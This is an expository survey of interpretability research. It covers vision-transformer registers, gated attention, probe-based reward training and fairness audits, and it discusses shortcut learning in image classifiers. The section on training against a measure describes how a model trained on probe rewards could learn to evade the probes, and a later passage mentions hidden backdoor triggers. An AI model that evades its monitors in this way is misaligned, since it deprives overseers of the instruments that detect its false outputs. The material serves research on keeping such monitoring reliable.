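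Maps of DINOv2's attention had bright spots in empty parts of the background. About 2% of the tokens had a norm, or length, roughly ten times that of the rest. A probe could identify a normal token's position in the picture 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm token's position only 22.8% of the time. Classifying aircraft from a single token was 17.1% accurate with normal tokens and 79.1% accurate with high-norm ones. Darcet and colleagues inferred that the network reuses patches with little content, such as blank sky, to store information about the whole picture.

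If the network was recycling tokens for storage, giving it separate storage should make that unnecessary. "Vision Transformers Need Registers" tested this by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the picture and are discarded at the end. The high-norm tokens disappeared, as predicted. DINOv2's score for locating objects on one standard dataset rose from 35.3 to 55.4, and its ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. The results for other networks were mixed. DeiT-III, trained with labels, improved from 11.7 to 27.1 at locating objects, with no change in ImageNet accuracy. OpenCLIP, trained on pictures with captions, fell from 38.8 to 37.1 at locating objects, even though registers removed its high-norm tokens too.

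*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on DINOv2 and confirmed that registers clean up the attention maps and slightly improve ImageNet accuracy. Comparing the results by model size casts doubt on the reason for the improvement.

| DINOv2 model | High-norm tokens before registers? | Accuracy without registers | Accuracy with registers | Gain in points |
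|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No | 81.15% | 81.65% | 0.50 |
| Base | No | 84.33% | 84.71% | 0.38 |
| Large | The two studies differ | 86.12% | 86.80% | 0.68 |
| Giant | Yes | 86.90% | 87.29% | 0.39 |

The small and base models gained about as much as the giant one, although they had no high-norm tokens to remove. Registers may help simply by giving the network more room for computation. That would also explain why Darcet and colleagues found that one register was enough to remove the visible spots, but ImageNet accuracy kept improving as they added more.

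The diagnosis explains why object location improved so much in DINOv2, but perhaps not the half-point gain in accuracy. Researchers in machine translation had already tried extra memory tokens in 2020, and someone who tested the idea on ImageNet could have found that gain without looking at an attention map. They would have had little reason to connect the gain with the failure of LOST.

The diagnosis also holds less widely than it first seemed. Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm tokens in some small models, so size alone does not cause them. In one transformer that shrinks its map of the picture in stages, a probe could read the position of every high-norm token, the opposite of the DINOv2 result. They write that the origin of these tokens is still unknown, though there has been progress on the mechanism. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons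 that create the high-norm tokens and shows that editing those neurons' activations can imitate registers in an existing model.

### Gates and attention sinks

Language models have a similar quirk. An attention head gives a weight to each token available to it and outputs a weighted sum of their contents. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the head has to assign them even when no token is useful. Often the weight goes to the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token received 46.7% of all attention in its baseline model.

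They tested gates, which scale a signal up or down depending on the input:

Y′ = Y · σ(XW), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here Y is the signal, X is the model's current representation of the token, and W contains the gate's weights. The value of σ is always between 0 and 1. If XW is −3 for some head, σ is about 0.05, so the head contributes almost nothing.

The team compared more than 30 variants. The model in the comparisons below had 15 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

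| Change to the model | Added parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 |
| More attention heads | 201 million | 5.953 |
| A gate on every number in each head's output | 201 million | 5.761 |
| A single gate for each head's output | 1.6 million | 5.792 |
| A gate on the queries, which determine where a head looks | 201 million | 5.981 |
| A gate after the attention layer's final step | 100 million | 6.017 |

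The best gate also raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8, and cut attention to the first token to 4.8%. A single gate per head adds almost no parameters and still does much better than extra heads with 201 million parameters, so extra size does not explain the gain.

This is the best-controlled of these cases, but Qiu and colleagues worked out most of the explanation after the search, from which gates had worked. Ordinary attention applies no nonlinear function to a token's content between the step that reads it and the step that combines the heads' outputs. The two steps are therefore equivalent to a single linear step, like the stack of linear layers that reduced to a single weighted sum. A gate between the two steps prevents this, but gates before or after them do not, and those gates barely helped. Qiu and colleagues also credit sparsity, meaning that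 most gate values are close to zero, so a head passes on only a little of its output at a time. They attribute the disappearance of the attention sink to this sparsity too.

An earlier finding did help Qiu and colleagues decide what to search. Another design used gates to choose among several "experts" within an attention layer. When they reduced the number of experts to one, there was nothing left to choose, yet much of the benefit remained, so the gate itself had to be useful. This was ablation applied to a design instead of a trained network, and it didn't require knowing what any neuron represents.

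### Correcting the data

Understanding a model can also improve it by exposing faults in its data. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City's power grid. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of underground cables going back to the 1880s. Complex methods, including boosting and support vector machines, did no better than logistic regression, as expected when data is noisy and many models perform equally well. But the power engineers could discuss a logistic regression model, and their comments helped the team find problems in the dataset and refine its question. Rudin credits interpretability with an overall gain in accuracy.

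Rudin doesn't say how much accuracy improved, and a figure would be hard to interpret, because a team that cleans its data and redefines what it is predicting measures accuracy on a different test afterward. The engineers might also have found some of the errors by looking at the records themselves. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because an engineer who sees a weight with the wrong sign knows which records to check. An engineer who only searches over models takes the data as given and can't discover that a column is wrong.

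Influence functions can automate part of this work by estimating how much each training example affected a model's predictions. Orgad and colleagues cite research that used them to find mislabelled examples. They also cite a robot-learning project that identified harmful demonstrations and reached state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data.

### Explanations as a training signal

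Some researchers feed explanations back into training automatically. In *IMPACTX*, Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2025) begin with a trained image classifier and use SHAP, a feature attribution method, to map how much each part of a training picture counts towards the correct label. They then freeze the classifier's feature layers and add a second branch. The branch compresses the picture into 512 numbers and has to reconstruct the SHAP map from them. A new final layer receives these numbers together with the original features. The training loss is

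loss = classification error + λ · error in the reconstructed map

where λ sets how much the maps matter. For a new picture, the branch supplies its own map, so the system no longer needs SHAP.

Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three networks and three datasets. The gains ranged from 0.24 points, for a network that was already 98.76% accurate, to 4.72 points. However, the second branch has nearly the same design as the classifier, so the new system is much larger than the one it was compared with. Training the same branch with λ = 0 would isolate the effect of the maps, but the lowest value Apicella and colleagues list is 0.2. An older method from the same group, which also gives the classifier an encoding of SHAP maps, improved accuracy by at most 0.4 points. This is weak evidence that an extra branch doesn't help much by itself.

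Even if the maps do cause the gain, nobody has to look at them. The system uses an explanation method to create another training target, which can raise accuracy without anyone understanding the network better. Human understanding matters more in the many related methods where a person marks which parts of an explanation are wrong and the network trains on the corrections.

Apicella and colleagues summarise a 2022 review by Weber and colleagues, which sorts the methods for improving performance into four groups. These methods use explanations to select or create training data, rescale a network's intermediate features, add a term to the loss, or alter the gradient. The review also covers attempts to speed up convergence and make models more robust or efficient. A list of methods doesn't show how often they beat a simpler change that needs the same resources.

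### How often insights change practice

Successful cases are weak evidence of the success rate, because failed attempts seldom become papers. Orgad and colleagues collected many successes but acknowledge that these are a small fraction of the literature. They cite a 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that other researchers cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas rather than for changes they led to in training, architecture or evaluation. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were judged insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

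They attribute much of this to incentives. In mainstream machine learning, a new method has to improve results on an established benchmark. Interpretability researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful, and they tend to compare it only with other interpretability methods.

Orgad and colleagues therefore propose judging work by how concretely it specifies an action and how well it shows that the action helps. The most demanding part of their test is a comparison with ordinary alternatives, such as prompting or fine-tuning, on standard measures like accuracy. Interpretability methods often fail this part; on AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, prompting and fine-tuning often did better. The test also requires that an insight carry over to other models and that a fix leave unrelated abilities intact. Gated attention does well by these standards. Registers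 do less well, given OpenCLIP's result, and *IMPACTX* lacks the most important comparison.

One objection is that nobody can yet tell which techniques will be useful. The researcher David Bau defends curiosity-driven work for this reason. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work has value, and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible.

### Interpretability inside the training run

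The startup Goodfire wants to use interpretability during training itself. Its February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by Thomas McGrath, describes current practice as guess and check. Developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or settings, and train again. Under "intentional design", they would instead look at what the model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts to keep.

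In McGrath's illustration, a language model trains on text that does simple arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. By default, it gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. A sparse autoencoder can split the gradient into labelled features, so a developer can see that the model is learning both. Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient does not work, because the model learns to represent the same thing another way. McGrath writes that other algorithms do let developers choose what the model learns, but that so far they can shape only relatively simple behaviours. They also depend on how well the labels describe what the features do, which is uncertain for sparse autoencoders.

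McGrath argues that this respects Sutton's lesson because it puts more computation into training and doesn't write human rules into the network. The argument is only partly convincing, because a person or another model still has to decide what is worth learning. But those decisions can be limited to how the model behaves, such as how it talks, and the model can discover the arithmetic itself.

In a first large test, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. The Goodfire researchers used Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, checked the claims in Gemma's answers. The researchers then trained small probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts. One probe finds the claims in a text, and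 another estimates the probability that each is false.

When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to decide, in a separate context, whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes estimate whether a retraction or correction has dealt with the problem. Their scores enter the reward for reinforcement learning:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma scores the first two factors from the text. Because the factors are multiplied, a correction that does well on the probe but is unreadable gets a low overall score.

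The finished system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but only part of this reduction comes from a change in the model itself. For every 100 false claims the original makes, the trained model makes about 90 when it answers without help. When corrections are inserted into the text as it writes, the model makes about 35 fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The corrections themselves remove another 13. Reaching 58% also requires generating 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and using the probes to choose one. When corrections aren't inserted into the running text, the reduction is 31%, about the same as for an untrained Gemma that has the monitoring probes and does insert its corrections. Much of the benefit therefore comes from monitoring the model while it writes, and less from training on the probes' scores.

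The side effects were small. The trained model made as many claims per answer as before, so it had not simply become vaguer. Most benchmark scores hardly changed, although MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini supplied the training labels and graded the final answers, so its mistakes could affect both training and evaluation, but Prasad and colleagues also checked samples by hand.

This work does compare the probes with a simple alternative, Gemma's own written grades. The researchers generated up to 256 corrections for each false claim with the untrained model, then used either the probes or the grades to choose the best one. With 256 corrections to choose from, the probes' choices were successful nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations therefore contain information about which corrections are good that its written grades don't reflect. Computing the rewards for 300 training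 steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search.

### Training against a measure

The main objection to such methods is that training against a measure can make it uninformative. A probe's score is useful because, in the model the probe was trained on, it correlates with something people care about, such as whether a claim is false. Training can improve the score by making the model stop producing false claims, or by changing how the model represents them so that the probe no longer detects them. If the second is easier, the false claims continue and developers lose the instrument that could have detected them. Choosing among parts of the gradient carries a similar risk, because the model may instead learn the unwanted lesson through parts that nobody has labelled correctly.

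Goodfire accepts that naive versions fail in this way. In *Features as Rewards*, the reward comes from probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text. The new model therefore can't increase its reward by changing its internal representations alone. Its text can still mislead the probes, for instance with a false correction that the original model would treat as correct, and the legibility and relevance scores do not rule this out.

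The results so far favour Goodfire. The share of corrections that Gemini judged successful rose during training, which would not happen if the model were learning only to fool the probes. The reward probes also worked equally well for selecting corrections when applied to the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's. But training lasted only 360 steps, the model had 12 billion parameters, and the behaviour was one that can be checked with a search engine. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training might make it easier to evade the probes than to tell the truth.

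The case for sharing methods is therefore stronger than the case for sharing everything. A probe developed for training may work just as well in a safety check, and the same person can build both. Some researchers object even to sharing methods, because they think interpretability should serve only safety and see performance gains as a dual-use problem. A more specific problem is that a probe that helped train a model is no longer an independent check on it.

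Goodfire proposes to train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. Tools used in training have to run on little compute, while a developer can run slow and thorough ones for a single examination before release. McGrath calls this and the other solutions hypothetical. He also points out that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent features, so a model that learned to evade one of them might evade the others too.

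## Why an audit asks a different question from accuracy work

A developer who works on accuracy wants to know what would lower a model's average error, and can ignore a fault that hardly changes the average. An auditor wants to know whether the output depends on some property A, such as an applicant's race or a mark in the corner of a scan, and which people this affects. The auditor also has to judge how likely it is that the audit has missed a dependence. So methods that developers built to raise accuracy may or may not work in audits (when they do, this is called transfer). Goodfire's plan to train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another assumes that the same kinds of tools suit both jobs.

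### Three definitions that can disagree

Let f(x, a) be the model's decision when A has the value a and x stands for all the other inputs. If A has just two values, a and a′, the dependence on A under intervention is

D = P( f(x, a) ≠ f(x, a′) )

D is the share of cases in which the decision changes when only A changes. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) use this measure in *Fairness Testing* for software that makes decisions about people. If A has more than two values, they count a case when any other value would change the decision. An auditor can estimate D with black-box access and without knowing the right decisions. *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of language models that simulate people's susceptibility to misinformation, uses a similar measure called the flip rate. The study also records the average change in the model's probability, since a drop from 0.9 to 0.6 may not change the decision.

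Other definitions of bias compare groups of people. Let Ŷ be the model's decision and Y the true outcome. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equalized odds, a criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires equal rates among people with the same true outcome:

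P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Suppose a bank has 100 green and 100 purple applicants (the colours come from Galhotra and colleagues). High earners make up 80 of the green applicants and 40 of the purple ones. In both groups, 75% of high earners and 25% of low earners would repay a loan. The bank considers four rules:

- "Income" approves every high earner.
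- "Equal rates" approves every purple high earner and, by lottery, half of the green ones.
- "Equal odds" approves every purple high earner and uses lotteries to approve 86% of green high earners and 38% of purple low earners.
- "Perfect" approves exactly those who would repay, using financial records that leave out colour.

| Rule | Accuracy | Decisions that change with colour (D) | Approved: green, purple | Approved among those who would repay | Approved among those who would default |
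|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75% | 0% | 80%, 40% | 92%, 67% | 57%, 18% |
| Equal rates | 65% | 30% | 40%, 40% | 46%, 67% | 29%, 18% |
| Equal odds | 67% | 24% | 69%, 63% | 79%, 79% | 49%, 49% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 65%, 45% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |

Each of the first three rules satisfies one definition and violates the other two. The income rule does not use colour, so D is zero, but it approves twice as many green applicants as purple. The "equal rates" and "equal odds" rules each equalise one set of rates by treating some applicants differently because of their colour. Even the perfect rule violates demographic parity, because more green applicants would repay. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in demographic parity.

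Real software can show the same disagreement. Galhotra and colleagues tested a decision tree that other researchers had designed to treat men and women equally when predicting income from census data. The rates for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, yet changing only gender changed 11.27% of the outputs. The changes must have gone in both directions and almost cancelled out. Galhotra and colleagues generated the inputs at random, so some may describe people unlike anyone in the census.

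D can also miss disparities that arise through inputs correlated with A. In 2016, Amazon used software to choose areas for free same-day delivery, and it left out minority neighbourhoods, often when every surrounding neighbourhood was included. The software did not explicitly consider race, so there was no race entry to change and D for race would have been zero, but its other inputs correlated with race. An auditor can catch this by comparing groups or by changing the correlated inputs too, though the second method requires deciding which of them count as part of A.

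Comparing groups isn't enough either. Hardt and colleagues prove that an auditor who uses only the outcome, the group and the score can be unable to distinguish two very different situations. In one, an insurer's score combines a person's group with their driving record. In the other, a lender's score is just income, which differs between groups and directly predicts repayment. Many people would call the first score profiling and the second reasonable. To tell them apart, an auditor has to change the inputs or know what they mean.

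### A shortcut that raises accuracy

Suppose a model classifies scans from a hospital where half the patients have a disease. A tag on the scan matches the correct label in 95% of cases, while the real sign of the disease matches it in 88%. If their errors are independent, the tag is right in 72% of the cases where they disagree. The most accurate classifier therefore ignores the sign and uses only the tag.

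| Model | Accuracy at the original hospital | Accuracy at a hospital where the tag is uninformative | Predictions that change with the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the tag | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| Follows the sign | 88% | 88% | 0% |

Dropping the tag lowers accuracy on the original test by 7 points. At the second hospital, the model that follows the tag does no better than chance, while the other keeps its accuracy as long as the sign means the same thing there. Adding some scans from the second hospital to the test set may not expose the problem, because the model that follows the tag still has the higher overall accuracy until these scans make up about 16% of the set. But an auditor who thinks of the tag can reveal the dependence by editing the tag on the original scans, without any scans from elsewhere.

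This fits a formal definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. Once the core part is known, the spurious part adds information about the label in the training data but none when the model is used. A model that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut.

Experiments show the same pattern. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which colour matched the label in 98% of training cases but only 2% of test cases. An ordinary model's accuracy approached 99% in training and fell to 14% on the test, while a model that used only shape stayed near 85% on both. The ordinary model did worse than chance on the test because the colour cue was reversed, which is harsher than the uninformative tag. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized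 Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports a less extreme case with pictures of vehicles. Strengthening the link between colour and category from 0.75 to 0.9 raised accuracy for trucks by 4.2% in the biased setting but lowered the detection score for trucks on an unbiased test set by 21%.

### A dependence too small for accuracy to reveal

Now suppose that a model is 90% accurate and that changing A would change 0.1% of its decisions. Removing the dependence can move accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, and by less if some of the changed decisions become right and others wrong. With 10,000 test cases, the standard error of the accuracy is

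√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003

or 0.3 points, three times the largest possible effect. The test would need about 360,000 labelled cases before 0.1 points amounted to two standard errors.

Yet among a million people, the dependence affects 1,000. If all 1,000 belong to a group that makes up 0.2% of the population, half of the decisions about that group depend on A. The test set contains only about 20 members of the group, so even a separate accuracy figure for them would be very imprecise.

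Testing the dependence directly works much better. Changing only A in the same 10,000 cases would change about ten decisions, and the chance of seeing no change is about 1 in 22,000. Even if none of 10,000 randomly chosen decisions changes, the auditor can be 95% confident only that D is below about 0.03%, which allows for up to about 300 affected people in a million.

The clean result also covers only the property that the auditor tested. One of the datasets in *Fairness Testing* describes each loan applicant by 20 characteristics, which form more than a million combinations to test. Measuring D exactly for just one combination requires running the software on every possible input, which Galhotra and colleagues call infeasible for any nontrivial program. Their tool samples inputs instead. It also skips any combination that contains one that has already failed, because changing more characteristics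 can only raise the score. This saves less work when the software discriminates less.

### Equal accuracy, different inputs

Accuracy also may not show which inputs a model uses. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. In the hospital example, this would happen if the tag and the sign agreed on every scan. A model could then use either one, or both, with the same accuracy, and the random starting weights might determine which it used.

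D'Amour and colleagues distinguish an underspecified failure from a structural one, in which a model needs the shortcut to achieve the lowest error on the data. The tag that is right 95% of the time is an example of a structural failure, because any procedure that minimises error will use it. A developer can avoid an underspecified failure without losing accuracy by choosing a different model from the equally good ones, whereas fixing a structural failure lowers the score on the original test.

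D'Amour and colleagues compared 100 versions of BERT, an early Google language model, that were fine-tuned with different random seeds but were otherwise identical. The versions scored about the same on the standard test but relied on gender cues to different degrees. Models that predict kidney injury from patients' records also had similar scores but differed in how much they relied on the timing of laboratory tests, which can reflect a hospital's routines as well as a patient's health. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) finds that independently trained vision models have partly different sets of high-risk images, which it attributes to the models using slightly different parts of the picture.

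Rudin treats the existence of many equally accurate models as an opportunity, because some of them may be readable, but it also makes an auditor's work harder. A clean audit of one model doesn't carry over to the next version, even if the developer changes only the random seed and the accuracy stays the same. Stress tests, which check how a model responds to a specific change in its inputs, can distinguish between such models, but only for the changes somebody thought to test.

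### The case for transfer

These examples show that an accuracy score is a poor audit, but methods developed to raise accuracy may still be good audit tools. One argument for this is that the same mechanisms produce right and wrong answers. The units that detect the tag cause both the 95% accuracy at the first hospital and the failure at the second, so a method that finds them is useful to both a developer and an auditor.

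A related argument is that the tools are general. Ablation shows what a component does whether or not anyone objects to it, and a probe can be trained to detect "false claim" or "female applicant" in the same activations. Orgad and colleagues hope that interpretability will help with performance, safety and audits alike. They note that biases and hallucinations can persist or get worse as models grow, so developers can't rely on scale to remove them. They also doubt that black-box testing alone can find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off only by a particular trigger. That is a good reason to look inside models, but it doesn't show that any existing tool will find a backdoor.

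The argument from incentives is that shortcuts hurt accuracy on new data, so developers who want their models to work everywhere have the same reason as auditors to look for shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* They studied models trained on the SQuAD dataset to answer questions by selecting words from a passage. A typical shortcut is to pick an answer close to words from the question. For each of five shortcuts, they measured how far accuracy fell on questions that the shortcut could not solve. They then ranked the models by average reliance on shortcuts and compared this ranking with rankings by accuracy on several datasets. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the models from most to least accurate gave the same order as ranking them from least to most reliant on shortcuts.

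| Dataset used to rank the models by accuracy | Correlation with the ranking by shortcuts |
|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD's own held-out questions | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

The results for AdversarialQA and NewsQA support the argument, although these datasets do only slightly better than SQuAD's own questions. SearchQA and NaturalQuestions do far worse. One reason is that the datasets contain the same shortcuts. A model that Štefánik and colleagues trained on SearchQA relied on them about five times as much as one trained on SQuAD. A shortcut can therefore improve accuracy on new data, and when it does, the improvement is not evidence that the model has stopped using the shortcut.

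Results also depend on which new data a model is tested on. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared language models' scores on different outside datasets after controlling for their accuracy on the original task. Depending on the model and the pair of datasets, better scores on one dataset went with either better or worse scores on the other. The incentive argument therefore holds only when the shortcut fails on the new data, as it does at the second hospital.

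### The case against transfer

An audit has to find a much larger share of a model's faults than accuracy work does. Suppose a model has five faults and a method has a 60% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. A developer who needs one fault to fix has a 99% chance of finding at least one, but an auditor who has to find all five has only an 8% chance of doing so.

Some faults also help accuracy. Where outcomes differ between groups, an insurer can predict claims better by using a person's group as well as their driving record, as in the first situation that Hardt and colleagues describe. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found a similar conflict in two models that answer questions about pictures. Training them on examples with misleading cues made them more accurate on new examples of that kind but less accurate on ordinary ones. A developer who keeps only the changes that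 raise accuracy on ordinary examples would reject this training. If developers also choose explanation methods by how much accuracy they gain, they may end up with methods that are good at finding faults that lower accuracy but poor at finding shortcuts that raise it.

An auditor also may not know what to look for. A developer can start from cases that the model gets wrong, but when the model relies on a feature that agrees with the labels, that reliance causes no test-set errors to investigate. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, found that several types of explanation failed when the spurious correlation was not known in advance, though *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some can work.

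The model's owner may also prefer a flattering explanation. Acting on a false explanation wastes the time of a developer trying to make a model more accurate, but a company under investigation may benefit from one. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* leaves open how anyone could prove an explanation "correct and not merely appeasing".

Owners can game simple statistics too. In an example from Galhotra and colleagues, a bank approves the 30% of green applicants with the most savings and a random 30% of purple applicants. An auditor who compares approval rates will find no difference. But if savings follow the same distribution in both groups, changing an applicant's colour would change 42% of decisions.

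### What experiments could settle

Some of these premises don't need an experiment. The purpose of an audit requires auditors to consider what they may have missed, and the hospital example is enough to prove that a fault can raise accuracy. Researchers can test how often faults do so, and they can also test the other premises, which are about what happens in practice.

| Premise | Experiment | Result that would favour transfer |
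|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers share mechanisms | Plant a fault in a model, then ablate the components that matter most for its ordinary accuracy | The fault disappears too |
| The tools are general | Rank methods by how much they help developers raise accuracy and by how many planted faults they reveal | The rankings agree, and the best methods beat simple tests |
| Shortcuts hurt accuracy on new data | Measure models' reliance on known shortcuts and their accuracy at many independent sites | Less reliance goes with higher accuracy at most sites |
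| Faults often help accuracy | Remove known dependences from many models and repeat the usual accuracy test | Accuracy rarely falls |
| Auditors miss faults they don't expect | Give auditors faulty and sound models, and tell only half the auditors what the fault might be | Both halves find the faults, with few false alarms |
| Owners prefer flattering explanations | Ask owners and outside auditors to choose explanations of the same faulty models | Both choose explanations that reveal the fault |

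Most of these experiments require planted faults, because researchers otherwise don't know which faults a method should find. But a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one, especially if it is a conspicuous mark that the model uses in every case. The experiments also need sound models, without the fault, because a method that reports a fault in every model would find all the planted ones and still be useless. Adebayo and colleagues found that feature attribution can wrongly indicate that a model relies on a spurious signal.

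## Finding hidden dependence on inputs in image classifiers

Image classifiers suit experiments with planted faults because people can see many of the shortcuts and can add them to a picture or remove them. Researchers often call reliance on such a shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on the questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see their faces.

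### Shortcuts that heatmaps exposed

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patches of a picture as statistics and passes them to a simple classifier. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and both did very well on held-out pictures of horses.

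To explain individual predictions, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards through a model and divides its output f(x) among the d pixels, so that the scores add up to the output:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

The deep network's scores were highest on the horse and its rider, but the Fisher vector model's were highest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the photograph's source. Nobody had noticed that these tags appeared mainly on horse pictures. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher vector model's "horse" score dropped sharply, while the deep network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The heatmap led them to the tag, and the edits established that the model depended on it. They concluded that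 the model would probably fail to recognise horses outside this collection.

Reading heatmaps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can inspect the groups. For horses it produced four groups: a horse with a rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures. It also revealed that the deep network had learned to use the padding in aeroplane pictures. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software pads the others at the edges, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand. This is good evidence that an explanation method can find a shortcut nobody suspects, at least when the shortcut occupies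 the same place in many pictures.

A more serious case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups reported networks that accurately detected the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way on two collections of X-rays.

| Collection | X-rays without COVID-19 | X-rays with COVID-19 |
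|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 112,120 from one US hospital | 408 from scientific publications and websites |
| Dataset II | 96,270 from one Spanish hospital | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region |

In Dataset I, anything that distinguishes the two sources also predicts the label. Networks trained on it did well on held-out X-rays from the same collection but lost half their predictive performance on Dataset II. Although Dataset II's sources were more alike, networks trained on it also did much worse on Dataset I. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, had the same problem.

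DeGrave and colleagues then made saliency maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted arrows, the shoulders, the edges of the picture or the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Separately, they trained networks to make X-rays without COVID-19 look convincingly like X-rays with it, and the reverse. The networks changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often changed the side markers and borders too.

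Finally, they edited the X-rays. In one pair, they swapped the side markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell about 280-fold for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. None of these swaps had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one.

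DeGrave and colleagues had two clues that an auditor may lack. The networks performed worse on outside data, and earlier work on pneumonia had shown that networks can use text on an X-ray. But a fall in performance doesn't reveal every shortcut. In both collections, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative X-rays, so a network could use position and keep some of its performance on outside data. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease, but this is an estimate, because the measured fall accounts for only half of their performance.

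A review from a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites this review and gives shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack. Some shortcuts, such as image sharpness, have no location for a heatmap to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one such property. If one of these networks can separate a dataset's positive X-rays from its negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, a popular public dataset, had shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast, while three datasets curated by medical professionals had neither. Because the method examines only the data, it cannot show which of the available shortcuts a classifier uses.

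### Whether a heatmap depends on the model

A heatmap can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised the labels of more than 95% of the training pictures. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

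| Method | How it scores a pixel | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output with respect to the pixel | Clear change |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of a late layer's channels | Clear change |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Almost none |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Product of the two methods above | Almost none |
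| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients averaged on a path from a blank picture, times the pixel's change | Signs change, but the object stays visible |

The object stays visible because gradient × input multiplies each gradient by its pixel's value, so pixels with a value of zero stay zero whatever the network has learned. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1. If a trained network's gradients are 2, −1, 3 and 1, the map is 0, 0, 3 and 1. With random gradients of −1, 2, −2 and 1, the map is 0, 0, −2 and 1. Both maps are nonzero only at the two bright pixels. The maps from guided backpropagation looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

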